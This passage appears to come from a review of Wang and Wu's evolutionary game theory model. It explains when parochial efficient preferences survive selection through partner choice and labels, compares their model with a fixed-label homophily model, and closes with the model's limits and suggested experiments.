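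Wang and Wu show that parochial efficient types remain dominant in every game when preferences are hidden. Morally constrained selfish types are dominated whenever the only efficient combination of actions gives the partners unequal payoffs, as in this example. A milder taste for one's own type may not be enough either. An earlier version of their paper studied agents who get extra utility from their own type but also care about outcomes with others. These agents succeed when preferences are visible, but when preferences are hidden, they may hesitate to leave a bad match.

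### Sorting by label

When a parochial efficient type is present, a stable outcome is fully assortative by label, meaning that everyone whose label might belong to a parochial agent has a partner with the same label. If agents with one label, 40% of whom are parochial, had partners with another label, 20% of whom are parochial, the parochial agents in the first group would expect at most 0.2m from their partners. They could expect 0.4m by pairing with others who share their label, so they would leave. By the same argument, every pair whose label might belong to a parochial agent must produce m, even if neither partner is parochial.

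Hidden types have to sort into different labels only if they would behave differently under the same agreement. In a game where selfish agents also want the efficient outcome, such as matching coils, selfish and parochial agents can share a label, mix freely and earn the same. But selfish agents would not keep the coin-flip agreement in the x–y game, so they cannot share a label with parochial agents in a stable outcome. The types are then fully segregated, even though preferences were initially hidden.

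In an earlier model by one of the two economists, agents' labels and their tendency to meet others with the same label are both fixed in advance. If some agents of each type have the wrong label, selfish behaviour can survive however strong the homophily is. Suppose 1% of residents have the newcomers' label, and newcomers make up 0.01% of the population. A newcomer looking for someone with its own label then finds a resident about 99% of the time, so newcomers who would cooperate with each other rarely meet.

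The result changes when players can identify each other's types perfectly. A resident type can then resist invasion by playing the best common action with its own type and the most damaging action against others. Homophily protects newcomers from some of this damage because they meet residents less often, so residents must also do well among themselves.

The two models differ on whether imperfect labels protect selfishness. In Wang and Wu's model, agents can leave a partner, and what others learn from their choices becomes part of their labels. In the other model, labels are fixed, so a rare type cannot separate itself from mislabelled residents. Wang and Wu find that parochial efficient types also succeed when agents start with some fixed information, so the freedom to leave and learn makes the difference. Their model identifies which outcomes would last, but not how agents would reach them,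 how long sorting would take, or what would happen if a cheat could keep a good reputation.

### Two types that prefer each other

A taste for the other type can also survive. Wang and Wu consider two equally common types in the same prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 3. Each type values the pair's total payoff when its partner is of the other type, and only its own payoff when its partner is of the same type. Mixed pairs cooperate and same-type pairs would defect, so everyone pairs with the other type and earns 4. No outside type can do better, because no pair produces more than 8 in total.

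If one type becomes more common, some of its members cannot find a partner of the other type. With shares of 60% and 40%, a third of the larger type has to pair with its own type and earns 3, so the larger type averages 3.67 while the smaller one still earns 4. The larger type then shrinks until the two shares are equal again.

Selection does not restore the shares of segregated types after a chance change. Two parochial efficient types, each preferring its own kind, would both average m/2 whatever their shares, so chance could eliminate either. Wang and Wu show more generally that a mixture of types can last only if all types earn the same, every pair produces a total of m, and partners of different types split it equally on average.

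### How far the result reaches

A dominant type does not necessarily take over, because dominance only requires earning at least as much as competitors. When preferences are visible, parochial efficient agents can coexist with morally constrained selfish agents and with any other types that earn m/2. The result therefore explains why selection does not remove parochial preferences, but in many games it does not explain why they would replace less exclusive ones.

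The model also has no search costs, so parochial agents who make up 1% of the population can find each other as easily as if they were the majority. Suppose instead that a parochial agent that fails to find its own type ends up with a selfish partner in the x–y game. It is indifferent between x and y, and earns 2 if it plays x. It then needs to find its own type more than a third of the time to beat the 3 that selfish agents earn. If each agent could inspect a limited number of random candidates, a parochial agent would need to inspect about 41 to reach that rate when its type is 1% of the population.

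The model also requires every agent to have a partner, so a parochial agent that refuses one partner is always matched with another. Agents consider only the next match, not how leaving might affect their later chances.

Experiments have not yet tested whether people have such preferences. According to Wang and Wu, the evidence that people value efficiency for its own sake is inconclusive, and experiments that assign partners cannot reveal a concern that people have only for partners they choose. They suggest letting participants discuss how they would play and form pairs by mutual consent. Once the pairs had settled, experimenters could have participants make the same choices about dividing money, once with their partner and once with someone else. If participants cared more about the total when dividing money with their partner, that would fit parochial efficiency, although they might also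 be more generous to someone they have come to know.
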